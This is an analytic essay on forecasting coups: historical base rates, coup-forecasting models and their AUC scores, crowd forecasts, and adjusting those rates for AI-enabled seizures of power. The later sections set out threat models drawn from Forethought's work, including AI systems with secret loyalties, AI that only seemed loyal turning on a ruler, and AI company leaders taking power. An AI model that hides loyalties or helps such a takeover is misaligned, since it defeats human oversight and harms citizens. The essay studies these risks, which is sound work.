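An economic shock may not multiply the risk of regime collapse by the same factor in rich countries as in poor ones, partly because it affects them differently. In a farming economy, a drought can ruin a large share of households and leave the government unable to pay its soldiers. Rich countries depend much less on rain and can usually borrow to support incomes and keep paying the army, so a similar loss of growth might barely raise their risk. But it could also multiply the risk by more than in poor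 countries if the crisis destroyed whatever had kept the risk so low, for example by leaving the government unable to borrow.

The effect of applying Kim's estimate to a country with a yearly coup risk of 0.2 percent depends heavily on the method. Adding 9 to 11 percentage points would raise the risk about fiftyfold, to around 10 percent, while treating the same finding as a multiplier of three to four would raise it to between 0.6 and 0.8 percent. The multiplier is easier to defend because it allows for whatever makes coups rare in rich democracies, but data from countries where coups are common cannot establish that it is right.

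## How well statistical models forecast coups

A forecaster who multiplies a base rate by separate factors for poverty, recession and civil war may count some of the same risk twice. A statistical model avoids this by estimating all the factors together from past cases. The published models are good at ranking countries by risk, but most countries near the top of their lists do not have a coup that year.

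### The forecasting systems

One of the best-known models comes from the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, try to predict, two years ahead, the start of a civil war, a genocide, a state's collapse or a sharp turn away from democracy. They compared 117 such cases with stable countries from the same region and year. The model correctly classified about 80 percent of both groups using four facts about each country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

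Jay Ulfelder, the task force's research director when that model came out, published yearly lists of countries at risk of a coup from 2012 to 2015. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (2017), the political scientists Michael Ward and Andreas Beger describe the broader six-month forecasts they had made for the task force since 2014, which covered any coup, rebellion or protest that brought a change of leader. The system combined seven models, each built around a theme such as economic instability or the spread of unrest from neighbouring countries. Ward and Beger also published separate coup forecasts for 2017 and 2020.

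CoupCast, which began at the foundation One Earth Future, used machine learning to estimate every country's coup risk each month. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) predicts "adverse regime transitions", which are moves from one of V-Dem's four regime types to a less democratic one. It averages the forecasts of three machine-learning models that draw on more than 400 variables.

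| System | What it predicts | Public forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ulfelder | Coup attempts within a year | 2012–2015 |
| Ward and Beger's coup models | Successful and failed coups within a year | 2017 and 2020 |
| CoupCast | Coups, month by month | Up to August 2021 |
| V-Dem | A fall in regime type within two years | Latest for 2022–2023 |

None of these projects' websites shows a forecast for 2026. CoupCast, now under Jonathan Powell, announced a relaunch for spring 2025. Djuve's newer project, *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, offers monthly forecasts up to three years ahead and models coups and self-coups separately.

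### What the accuracy scores mean

Predictive Heuristics, Beger's website, reports the 2020 coup model's results in test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. Coup attempts occurred in 18 of about 1,500 country-years, a rate of 0.012. The model had an AUC-ROC of 0.810 and an AUC-PR of 0.047.

AUC-ROC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. With only 18 attempts, the true figure for this model could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.93.

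AUC-PR measures what share of a model's alarms are right. The calculation goes down the list of predictions from the highest risk and, at each real coup attempt, takes the share of alarms up to that point that were right. If the first attempt is tenth on the list, that share is one in ten, and if the second is fortieth, it is two in forty. The AUC-PR is roughly the average of these shares over all the attempts. A random order would score about 0.012 here. The model scored four times that, but on average only about one alarm in 21 was right.

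### Why most alarms are false

The rarity of coups explains why the two scores seem to conflict. According to The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), Ulfelder expected nearly 80 percent of the countries with coup attempts to be in the riskiest fifth of the list. The table applies that rate to a test the size of Beger and Ward's.

| Model's ranking | Coup attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
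| Riskiest fifth | 14 | 286 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 1,196 | 1,200 |
| Total | 18 | 1,482 | 1,500 |

A model that sorted countries into only these two groups would have an AUC-ROC of about 0.79, close to the real model's. A country in the top group is 14 times as likely to have a coup attempt as one outside it, but 286 of the 300 alarms, or 95 percent, are false. Even if a far better model caught 17 of the 18 attempts and raised false alarms in only 5 percent of the other cases, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

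The task force's 80 percent accuracy is easy to misread for the same reason. Goldstone and colleagues chose three stable cases for each case of instability, but instability began in only 1.9 percent of country-years worldwide. At that rate, the model would catch about 15 of the 19 cases in 1,000 country-years and raise about 179 false alarms, so only 8 percent of its alarms would be right.

A coup forecast can be accurate even if no coup attempt follows. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) gave Burundi the highest risk of an attempt that year, at 12 percent. If that figure was right, about seven out of eight countries with the same risk would have no attempt. Such forecasts can be checked by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of attempts that occur. The 2017 forecasts added up to about five attempts worldwide, which Ward and Beger thought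 was probably too high because recent years had averaged two to four.

### How the forecasts fared

Forecasters had an early success with Thailand's coup of May 2014. Ward and Beger had ranked the country's risk fourth in the world for the six months from April, and Ulfelder had ranked it tenth for the year. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) presented this as an answer to people who doubt that rare political events can be forecast. A reader pointed out that the model had given Thailand only a 9 percent chance.

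Beger replied that Thailand's 9 percent risk was 50 times the base rate, but this compares a six-month forecast with a monthly rate. The monthly rate was about 0.17 percent, which compounds to about 1 percent over six months, so Thailand's forecast risk was about nine times the average. That is still a useful warning, although one coup can't show whether 9 percent was right.

The forecasts did less well on Yemen, where rebels forced out the president in January 2015. The four highest forecasts for that half-year were for Burkina Faso, Egypt, Ukraine and India, according to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015). Forecasting was partly successful for Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. Ward and Beger's later model placed Turkey 26th using data from before the attempt, but they built the model afterward, and Ulfelder's 2015 forecasts had not rated Turkey a high risk.

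CoupCast's public series ends in August 2021, partway through a wave of coups in the Sahel, the region just south of the Sahara, that would have been a good test of its forecasts. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* reports that CoupCast's forecasts showed a significant risk in Mali in May 2022, the month the government said it had stopped a coup. Observers doubted the government's account, so it is unclear whether the forecast came true.

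A model built by student researchers at LSE gave Burkina Faso a high risk of a coup before its 2022 coups. Nine of the ten past cases most like it had led to coups. However, the test was retrospective, and another coup was easy to predict in countries like Mali that had just had one, while the first coup in a series is harder to forecast.

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the task force's model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings were not the only reason. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. A model that is accurate on old data can therefore be inaccurate later.

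### Human forecasters and the Poisson formula

People who forecast coups often start from a base rate and a short calculation. For a 2024 forecasting question, a participant called efosong put the chance of a successful coup in Africa in the next six months at 48 percent. Efosong also got about 70 percent from the Cline Center's data, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, well above the other participants' 40 to 50 percent.

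Efosong used the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of at least one event when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is r a year and the period is t years, then

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. Another participant, ctsats, counted 1.65 successful African coups a year from 1960 to 2023 in Powell and Thyne's data. The formula gives 1 − e^(−1.65), or 81 percent, for a full year. Ctsats then halved this to get 40 percent for six months.

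Halving the annual probability is a mistake, because some years have coups in both halves. Halving the annual rate instead gives 0.825 coups per half-year, or a 56 percent chance of at least one. Efosong's 70 percent implies about 1.2 coups per half-year. About 16 of the 30 percentage points between the two forecasts therefore come from halving the probability, and 14 come from the Cline Center's broader definition of a coup.

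The choice of years matters even more. In a later exchange on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), ctsats counted only from 2000 and found about one successful coup a year, which gives a 39 percent chance of at least one in six months. Efosong checked what share of six-month periods contained a coup in Powell and Thyne's data and also got 39 percent since 2000, so the formula works well here. But the share was 29 percent in the 2010s and 85 percent in the 2020s up to that point. Yekple and Mitkov's *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (2026) counts eleven African coups from 2020 to 2025, which implies a 60 percent chance for six months.

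In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024), a crowd of 95 forecasters put the chance of a successful coup at 53 percent at the end of September 2024, but none followed for a year. The forecast had fallen to 28 percent by October 2025, when an elite army unit seized power in Madagascar.

The eight published crowd forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.27 if each is scored by whether a coup followed within six months. A constant forecast of 48 percent would have scored slightly better, at 0.24. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 28 percent forecast, so this is weak evidence that the crowd should have stayed at the base rate.

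Research on experts supports the same conclusion. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reviews Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts, in which specialists had trouble predicting changes of leader better than simple extrapolation from base rates. They did better than chance, but struggled to outperform experts from other fields on questions in their own.

Crowd forecasts and statistical models can also agree closely. In early 2025, users of Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Russia a 25 percent chance, or about 1.9 percent a year. Ward and Beger's 2017 model gave Russia a 6 percent chance of a coup attempt and 2 to 1 odds that it would fail, which implies a 2 percent chance of a successful coup.

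### Simple rules and complex models

Much of the models' accuracy probably comes from a few slow-changing predictors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* reports that most scholars consider a history of coups the strongest structural risk factor. A CoupCast analyst writing in The Conversation counted 466 attempts since 1950 in only 95 countries, an average of about five each. In LSE's study, a coup in the past five years raised the predicted risk by about 10 percentage points, although the military's influence in government mattered more. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors by themselves.

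Regime type was the strongest predictor in the task force's model. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where polarized blocs compete without compromise. Its odds of instability were 37 times those of a full autocracy. Countries at the 75th percentile worldwide for infant mortality had six to seven times the odds of those at the 25th.

More complex methods have added little so far. Ulfelder ran a tournament of forecasting techniques and found that most produced similar forecasts when their users had the same knowledge of theory and data, according to The Monkey Cage (2012). The tools separated high-risk countries from low-risk ones well, but none was very precise. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) compares a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, on data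 from 2007 to 2016. The random forest had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) for successful coups (0.037 against 0.020) but a lower one for failed attempts (0.023 against 0.050).

All these models beat a forecast that gives every country the same risk, but so would a very crude rule. About half the world's countries have had a coup or an attempt since 1950. Suppose a forecaster marked those countries as risky and 17 of the next 18 attempts took place in them. The rule would then have an AUC-ROC of about 0.72, which is within the margin of error of Beger and Ward's 0.81. Their model may well be better than the rule, but 18 attempts are too few to be sure of that.

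The evidence is stronger for V-Dem's model, which predicts regime transitions. *V-Forecast* reports an AUC-PR of 0.45 in tests on the 2010s, about 11 times the base rate of 4 percent. Its AUC-ROC, 0.85, is only slightly higher than Beger and Ward's. Regime transitions are probably easier to predict than coups because V-Dem's scores show which countries are already close to the line between two regime types.

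### Rich democracies

Ulfelder's 2014 model gave the United States a 0.15 percent chance of a coup attempt that year. Ward and Beger's 2017 model gave it a 2 percent chance and ranked it 103rd of 161 countries by risk. That was well above most rich democracies, because US infant mortality is relatively high. If these annual rates held for 30 years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 4 percent under Ulfelder's model and 45 percent under Ward and Beger's.

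The accuracy scores, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR, depend only on the order of the forecasts, so they can't show which model's probabilities are closer to the true risk. If Ward and Beger divided every country's forecast risk by ten, neither score would change. A model also scores better for ranking Denmark below Mali, which people can do without a model. The test data include few or no coups in rich, old democracies, so they can't show whether a model can tell which of those democracies are at risk.

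Powell and Thyne's list also leaves out self-coups, so failing to predict South Korea's in 2024 would not count as an error for models that use it. LSE's study used the Cline Center's broader list, and its model entirely missed the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2023 storming of Brazil's government buildings. The researchers argue that a model of structural conditions cannot detect crises that come from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms.

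V-Dem's forecasting system comes closest to a real test because it counts a fall from liberal to electoral democracy as an adverse transition. The United States made that transition in 2025, but V-Dem's latest public forecasts covered only 2022 and 2023.

The task force's model classes every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy. If Polity's coders reclassified one of them as a partial democracy with factionalism, the model would multiply that country's odds of instability by about 14. A forecast for the United States would then depend mainly on whether Polity's disputed ratings of the country were right.

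## Adjusting historical rates for AI that can replace people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make seizures of power more likely even in established democracies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Everyone who has seized or held a state has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. In established democracies many of those people would refuse, which has helped to keep seizures of power rare.
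3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work while obeying only one person or a small group.
4. Historical rates therefore understate the risk once such AI is in use.

The first step is hard to dispute, although refusals don't always work. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, one of Forethought's examples, two senior US officials resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon, but a third then fired the prosecutor.

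It is harder to show that fear of refusal protects established democracies, because they have so many other advantages. Davidson cites evidence that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. But power may rarely be seized in these countries mainly because people in rich countries have less to gain from it, as Przeworski and Limongi suggest. If so, few would try to seize it even if they didn't need helpers, and AI would raise the risk by less.

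The third step requires AI that replaces people completely. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, that a leader whose soldiers and officials only use AI still depends on those people. Full replacement alone would not make the old rates too low. Someone would also have to want power, get the AI to obey them and keep equally good AI from their opponents.

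Forethought describes three risk factors for this. AI systems in the government or the armed forces could be openly loyal to one leader. They could appear to serve the public while secretly serving someone else. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that plans, persuades or designs weapons far better than anything their opponents have.

Secret loyalties are the hardest of these to fit into a historical rate, because the people best placed to create them run AI companies, and company leaders barely appear in lists of coups. The nearest precedents Davidson gives on AXRP are rich American companies that supported coups in poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the term "banana republic".

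### Which people AI can replace so far

AI has advanced unevenly across the jobs that a seizure of power involves. According to the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI systems in 2026 are already highly autonomous and surpass experts in some domains.

Persuasion is one of the relevant skills at which AI is most advanced. On AXRP in 2025, Davidson described an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI systems post in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the systems were about as persuasive as the top 1 percent of human commenters. The researchers didn't work at a leading AI company, which suggests that the result didn't require exceptional resources. But winning an argument with a stranger online is much easier than persuading an officer to risk prison, so AI persuasion is probably more useful to an elected leader who needs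 votes than to someone planning a military coup.

AI can also take over some of the work of informers and censors. Davidson thought the systems of 2025 could already do much of the monitoring and content moderation a repressive government would want. Officials also have chances to resist when their decisions require judgment. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* lists automating such decisions as one way AI could strengthen a state's control over its citizens. It also warns of the opposite danger, that governments could lose authority to private groups with powerful AI.

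Davidson expected AI to learn political strategy later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers to provide feedback for training. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell why.

Soldiers are much harder to replace. Drones already make a large difference in some battles, but no army has come close to replacing its infantry with machines. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would need to improve a lot before they could do everything a soldier does. Davidson thinks a more limited machine force might still be enough for a coup. But the regular army could then take back control, unless something held it back, such as pressure from a president who supported the coup.

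In late 2026, AI can do much of the work of persuading and watching people but little of physically coercing them. A forecaster could reasonably adjust the historical rate of executive aggrandizement somewhat already. A large adjustment to the rate of armed seizures depends on machines that do not yet exist, though they could arrive quickly if AI takes over most of the research to develop them.

### Davidson's 10 percent

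Davidson starts his estimate for the United States from the historical record, in which mature democracies have been robust to military coups but less so to takeovers by their own leaders. He then considers how AI would change this and arrives at a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup, a number he calls "very made up".

When asked on AXRP to explain the figure, Davidson says it is fairly likely that a very small number of companies will develop the most capable AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. He suggests giving each of these two steps a 40 percent chance.

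Two such steps give 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, rather than 10. To get 10 percent, the "fairly likely" conditions would need a combined probability of about 63 percent, such as three conditions at roughly 86 percent each. Davidson may have assumed something like this, but he doesn't include those conditions in the calculation.

Davidson also notices that the calculation covers only a takeover by a company, though a head of state could seize power too, and he wonders whether to add the two risks. If each route had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.84², or 29 percent. The total would probably be lower, because both routes require very capable AI and so are not independent. Davidson's steps still suggest a total between 16 and 29 percent, and he says while working through them that his figure should perhaps be higher.

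In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson gives the same 10 percent for the next 30 years and says political trends without AI would give about 2 percent. That 2 percent is 0.07 percent a year, which matches Treisman's estimate from V-Dem data. Accounting for AI raises the odds from 2:98 to 10:90, so Davidson in effect multiplies them by 5.4.

The risk would vary widely from year to year. Davidson expects the danger to emerge and be resolved within about four years, possibly with no election in that time. If all the extra risk fell in one four-year period, the risk in each of those years would be about 2.2 percent, more than 30 times the rate without AI.

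### A worked adjustment

Davidson's multiplier of 5.4 combines several effects. A forecaster can separate them by using the odds form of Bayes' rule to adjust the chances of an attempt, of success and of holding power one at a time.

Suppose a rich, old democracy has a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt in the next 30 years, as Ulfelder's 2014 model implies for the United States. Half of recorded coup attempts have succeeded, which gives a 2 percent chance of a successful seizure, the same as Davidson's figure without AI. An average autocratic regime has a 23 percent chance of lasting 30 years, so the chance of a seizure that lasts 30 years is about 0.5 percent.

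Suppose that AI triples the odds at each stage. The odds of an attempt rise from 4:96 to 12:96, a probability of 11 percent. The odds of success rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent, and the odds of lasting 30 years rise from 23:77 to 69:77, or 47 percent. The chance of a successful seizure is then 0.11 × 0.75, or about 8 percent, and the chance of one that lasts 30 years is about 4 percent. The table compares these results with those for other multipliers, all of them invented.

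| Effect of AI on the odds at each stage | Attempt | Success, if attempted | Lasts 30 years, if successful | Successful seizure | Seizure that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 50% | 23% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Halves them | 2% | 33% | 13% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| Triples them | 11% | 75% | 47% | 8% | 4% |
| Multiplies them by ten | 29% | 91% | 75% | 27% | 20% |

Changing the multipliers moves the risk of a successful seizure from 0.7 to 27 percent, a factor of about 40. Changing the base rate matters less, unless the rate is extreme. With tripled odds, Treisman's Polity and V-Dem estimates give 5 and 9 percent. Even the highest rate compatible with Przeworski and Limongi's record of no breakdowns, 11.5 percent over 30 years, gives 35 percent, seven times the Polity result. But with Przeworski's rate of 1 in 1.8 million, multiplying the odds by ten at every stage gives only 0.03 percent,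 so anyone who trusts that rate has little reason to worry about the multipliers.

AI that made every attempt succeed would only double the risk of a seizure, from 2 to 4 percent, because half of attempts already succeed. To reach Davidson's 10 percent, attempts would have to become at least two and a half times as likely. The number of people who would try therefore matters more in this calculation than their chance of success, though much of the argument about AI-enabled coups is about the latter. Those people would include company leaders, who hardly ever had the option before, and anyone tempted by better odds of success.

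### Holding power with AI

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), written before AI was very capable, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long regimes that try to control almost every part of life could last. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published, he asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began moving toward a market economy after Mao died.

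Caplan concludes that how long totalitarian rule lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime needs successors who believe in it, but contact with freer and richer countries weakens their belief, and a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals. He therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about world government, which would leave no freer countries for successors to compare their own system with. In Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

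Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, goes further. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued fixed goals for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. AI systems could store the goals without error, keep copies in many places and do all the work the institution needed to survive. If a system's goals seemed to be drifting, the institution could restart an original copy and ask it to judge whether they were.

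The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it expresses less confidence about preventing drift than about preserving information. It also assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Someone who seized a single country would meet that condition only if the country's lead in AI were large enough for it to dominate the others.

The table estimates roughly how much AI could extend a regime's life. It starts with the 4.8 percent yearly failure rate of the average autocratic regime and removes in turn the causes of collapse that Svolik counted, from coups by insiders (68 percent of unconstitutional removals) to assassination (7 percent).

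| Causes that AI eliminates | Yearly failure rate | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 23% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| Coups by insiders | 1.5% | 63% | 21% | 1 in 5 million |
| Also uprisings and public pressure | 0.6% | 84% | 56% | 0.3% |
| Also assassination | 0.24% | 93% | 79% | 9% |

Eliminating only coups by insiders would multiply the odds of lasting 30 years by almost six, so the tripling in the worked example is not extreme. Even a regime vulnerable only to foreign intervention would have just a 9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, which supports Caplan's emphasis on world government. The calculation is crude because Svolik's shares describe how leaders fell, rather than how regimes did, and because a ruler who is safe from one threat may live long enough to face another.

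Ageing may matter less than Caplan believes. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most regimes also survive their leader's death. But Caplan is mainly concerned with whether a regime stays totalitarian, and the Soviet and Chinese communist parties remained in power for decades after becoming less brutal. Replacing human successors with AI could prevent that softening even if it barely changed how long the regime lasted.

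AI could also create a cause of collapse that has no historical rate. A ruler who depended entirely on AI systems could lose power to them if they had only seemed loyal. Forethought's report on coups says a human coup might succeed temporarily and then end this way. The ruler's fall would not restore anyone else's freedom, so a forecaster interested in democracy shouldn't count it as a recovery.

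### Adjustments that lower the risk

AI could also reduce the odds at each stage. Soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders, and machines that reliably refused such orders would protect a democracy better than soldiers do. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law, and suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Davidson thinks AI systems built to maintain a balance of power could eventually make democracies much safer. In that case, the long-run multiplier would be below one, after a dangerous transition.

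Current law may not require such safeguards. Davidson believes that an army of robots loyal only to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he is not sure it would be illegal. Deciding who should interpret the law for the machines is also hard. Forethought warns that if all the machines deferred to one committee, that committee could stage a coup itself. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and that machines that enforced every law could prevent justified rebellions too. Davidson agrees that societies need to avoid locking in too much.

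Wider access to AI would make it harder for one group to outplan everyone else. Forethought recommends that legislators from several parties, courts, journalists and outside auditors get the most capable systems whenever the head of state or company executives do. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Wider access would probably help most against gradual takeovers, in which opponents have time to expose a plan or challenge it in court. It would help less against an armed seizure, because courts would still need someone to enforce their rulings.

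Armed forces may also adopt autonomous weapons slowly. In the worked example, tripled odds give a risk of 8 percent if they apply for all 30 years and about 4 percent if they apply only in the last ten. But delay reduces the long-run danger only if governments use the time to build safeguards, and Forethought expects military competition or a crisis to pressure them to adopt the weapons quickly.

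A forecaster who is unsure how these effects balance out should average the resulting probabilities, not the multipliers. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI halves the odds at each stage, a 50 percent chance that it triples them and a 20 percent chance that it multiplies them by ten. The average risk of a successful seizure is 9.7 percent, close to Davidson's figure, and more than half of that risk comes from the tenfold case. The average risk of a seizure that lasts 30 years is 6 percent, 13 times the risk without AI.

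### Other forecasters

Few public forecasts directly cover AI-enabled coups. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about authoritarian rule by any route in eight large democracies. The median expert's forecast for 2040 was 25 percent, assuming highly capable AI by 2030. If all eight countries had the same independent risk, that forecast implies about a 12 percent chance for each, or 0.9 percent a year.

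That is more than twice Davidson's average of 0.35 percent a year, but his figure allows for such AI coming late or never. The eight also include countries poorer than the United States, such as India. AI could affect several of them at once, so the assumption of independence is doubtful too. The experts and experienced forecasters in the survey also thought a major AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050, but that question was about deaths, not political power.

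will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, put a question about companies to users of Metaculus. In November 2025, the 59 people who had answered gave it a 6 percent chance. This isn't an upper limit on the risk of a takeover by a company, because a company whose AI ran the government's weapons could seize power without having an army of its own.

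## Whether political history can inform forecasts about AI at all

Adjusting a historical rate for AI makes sense only if the rate was a reasonable place to start. Some critics think it isn't, because nobody has ever seized a state with AI. The case for starting from history has four premises:

1. Forecasters have good reasons for choosing one set of past cases over another.
2. Those cases resemble a seizure of power with AI in the ways that matter.
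3. The causes that produced the old rate will keep operating.
4. There are enough cases to measure the rate.

If all four hold, the old rate is a sound prior. In practice, each holds for some questions about AI and fails for others.

### Choosing the cases

Anyone choosing past cases faces the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an example about a rodeo where 99 percent of the crowd got in without paying. The figure was 10 percent among former boy scouts and 33 percent among Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there, so there is no record of people exactly like him. The chance that he didn't pay could be 99, 10 or 33 percent, and these figures alone don't determine which is right.

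Many philosophers treat the reference class problem as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the other interpretations, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of confidence, have their own versions of it. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by giving a personal estimate instead of counting cases.

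The United States is in Alfred's position. The table shows four classes it belongs to. The rate for presidential democracies is rough and covers the decades since the Second World War.

| Class | Record of breakdowns | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | None since 1789 | 0%, with an upper limit of 32% |
| Democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975 | One in about 1,300 recent country-years | 2% |
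| Presidential democracies | Roughly 3 to 5 per 100 country-years | 60–79% |
| Democracies in an episode of decline | 65 of 84 completed declines | 77% by the end of the decline |

The United States is probably the only country that is rich, has a presidential system, has been a democracy for more than a century and is now in decline.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested trying several reference classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. Here they disagree badly, but some further thought helps. The rate for presidential democracies is the easiest to discount, since many of them were poor Latin American countries whose armies had long intervened in politics.

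Choosing between the rates for rich democracies and for declining ones is harder, because it is unclear whether wealth still protects a democracy once a decline has begun. There are reasons to prefer one reference class over another, but careful forecasters could still defend figures ten times apart.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 400 country-years a 1 percent risk of breakdown, and another gives each a 5 percent risk. The first implies about 4 breakdowns and the second about 20, so the outcomes will discredit at least one model. This method works for comparing models of coups worldwide, but it can't settle a dispute about a single country over the next few years, because both models give a breakdown there a low probability.

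### Company leaders and their nearest precedents

The historical lists consist mostly of generals and heads of state, and AI would give such people a new way to seize or keep power. The lists may be a weaker guide to what leaders of AI companies could do. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra notes that the top companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. The police and the army might then depend entirely on the leading company's systems for protection, even against that company.

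No company leader in the coup data had that kind of position, so writers have looked elsewhere for comparisons. The most popular is the British East India Company, chartered in 1600. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call it and its Dutch rival "company-states", trading firms whose charters allowed them to wage war, make peace and govern. The British company minted coins and levied taxes, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). By 1765 it controlled tax collection for about 20 million people and had a private army to enforce it, according to (Roughly) Daily.

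Allison Stanger's *AI Raj* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) compares the East India Company's gradual conquest with the rapid spread of DOGE, the cost-cutting body Elon Musk led, through American public life. The comparison shows that a private firm can take over public functions step by step until it governs. But the Company did this abroad, with its own government's permission, and never overthrew that government.

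How the Company lost power matters at least as much for a forecast. According to a review in Connections of Phillips and Sharman's book, military expansion cost so much that the Company came to depend on Parliament for money, and Parliament demanded more control in return. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territories. An AI company with enormous revenues and machines for soldiers might not need government money or face a mutiny. The historian William Dalrymple, quoted in Common Dreams' *Break Up Big Tech*, says governments still have the means to break up overly powerful companies but lack the nerve.

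Private armies are a closer match in one respect, because their commanders have sometimes turned on the governments that hired them. In 1450 Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain who had fought for the republic of Milan, blockaded the city and became its duke. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column toward Moscow, but Prigozhin called off the advance within a day. Like a company that supplied military AI, both men controlled forces that the state relied on. But they had to keep thousands of armed men willing to follow them, a constraint that AI might remove.

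Oligarchs, like AI company leaders, have wealth and influence inside their own country, but they usually have no armed force. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the government arrested him in 2003 and then dismantled his oil company. By contrast, Bidzina Ivanishvili gained power in Georgia by founding a party that won the 2012 election, a route to executive aggrandizement rather than to a coup. Talking Points Memo compares today's technology billionaires to the "nabobs" who made fortunes with the East India Company and were widely disliked when they came home.

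Nobody has a list of all the companies, mercenary captains and rich men who could have tried to seize a state, so we can't calculate a usable success rate for any of these groups. Forecasters have to rely on judgment instead. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, guess that if AI doesn't take over by itself, there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a company's chief executive will use it to become a dictator.

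### Whether the old causes will persist

If coups have been rare in democracies because they require soldiers and officials to cooperate, the old rate may not apply once AI removes that requirement. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that relationships in past data may not hold once the conditions behind them change. More data on twentieth-century coups wouldn't help, because those coups all took place when that cooperation was still necessary.

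Data on present AI systems don't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from the technology that exists now. Likewise, the absence of AI-enabled coups so far is evidence only about the risk from current systems.

The best reason to expect the old causes to persist comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", a general-purpose one like electricity or the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, its development into products and its spread among users. The last stage can be slow even when the first is fast. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan's evidence includes Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free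 users, and fewer than 7 percent of paying ones, were using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

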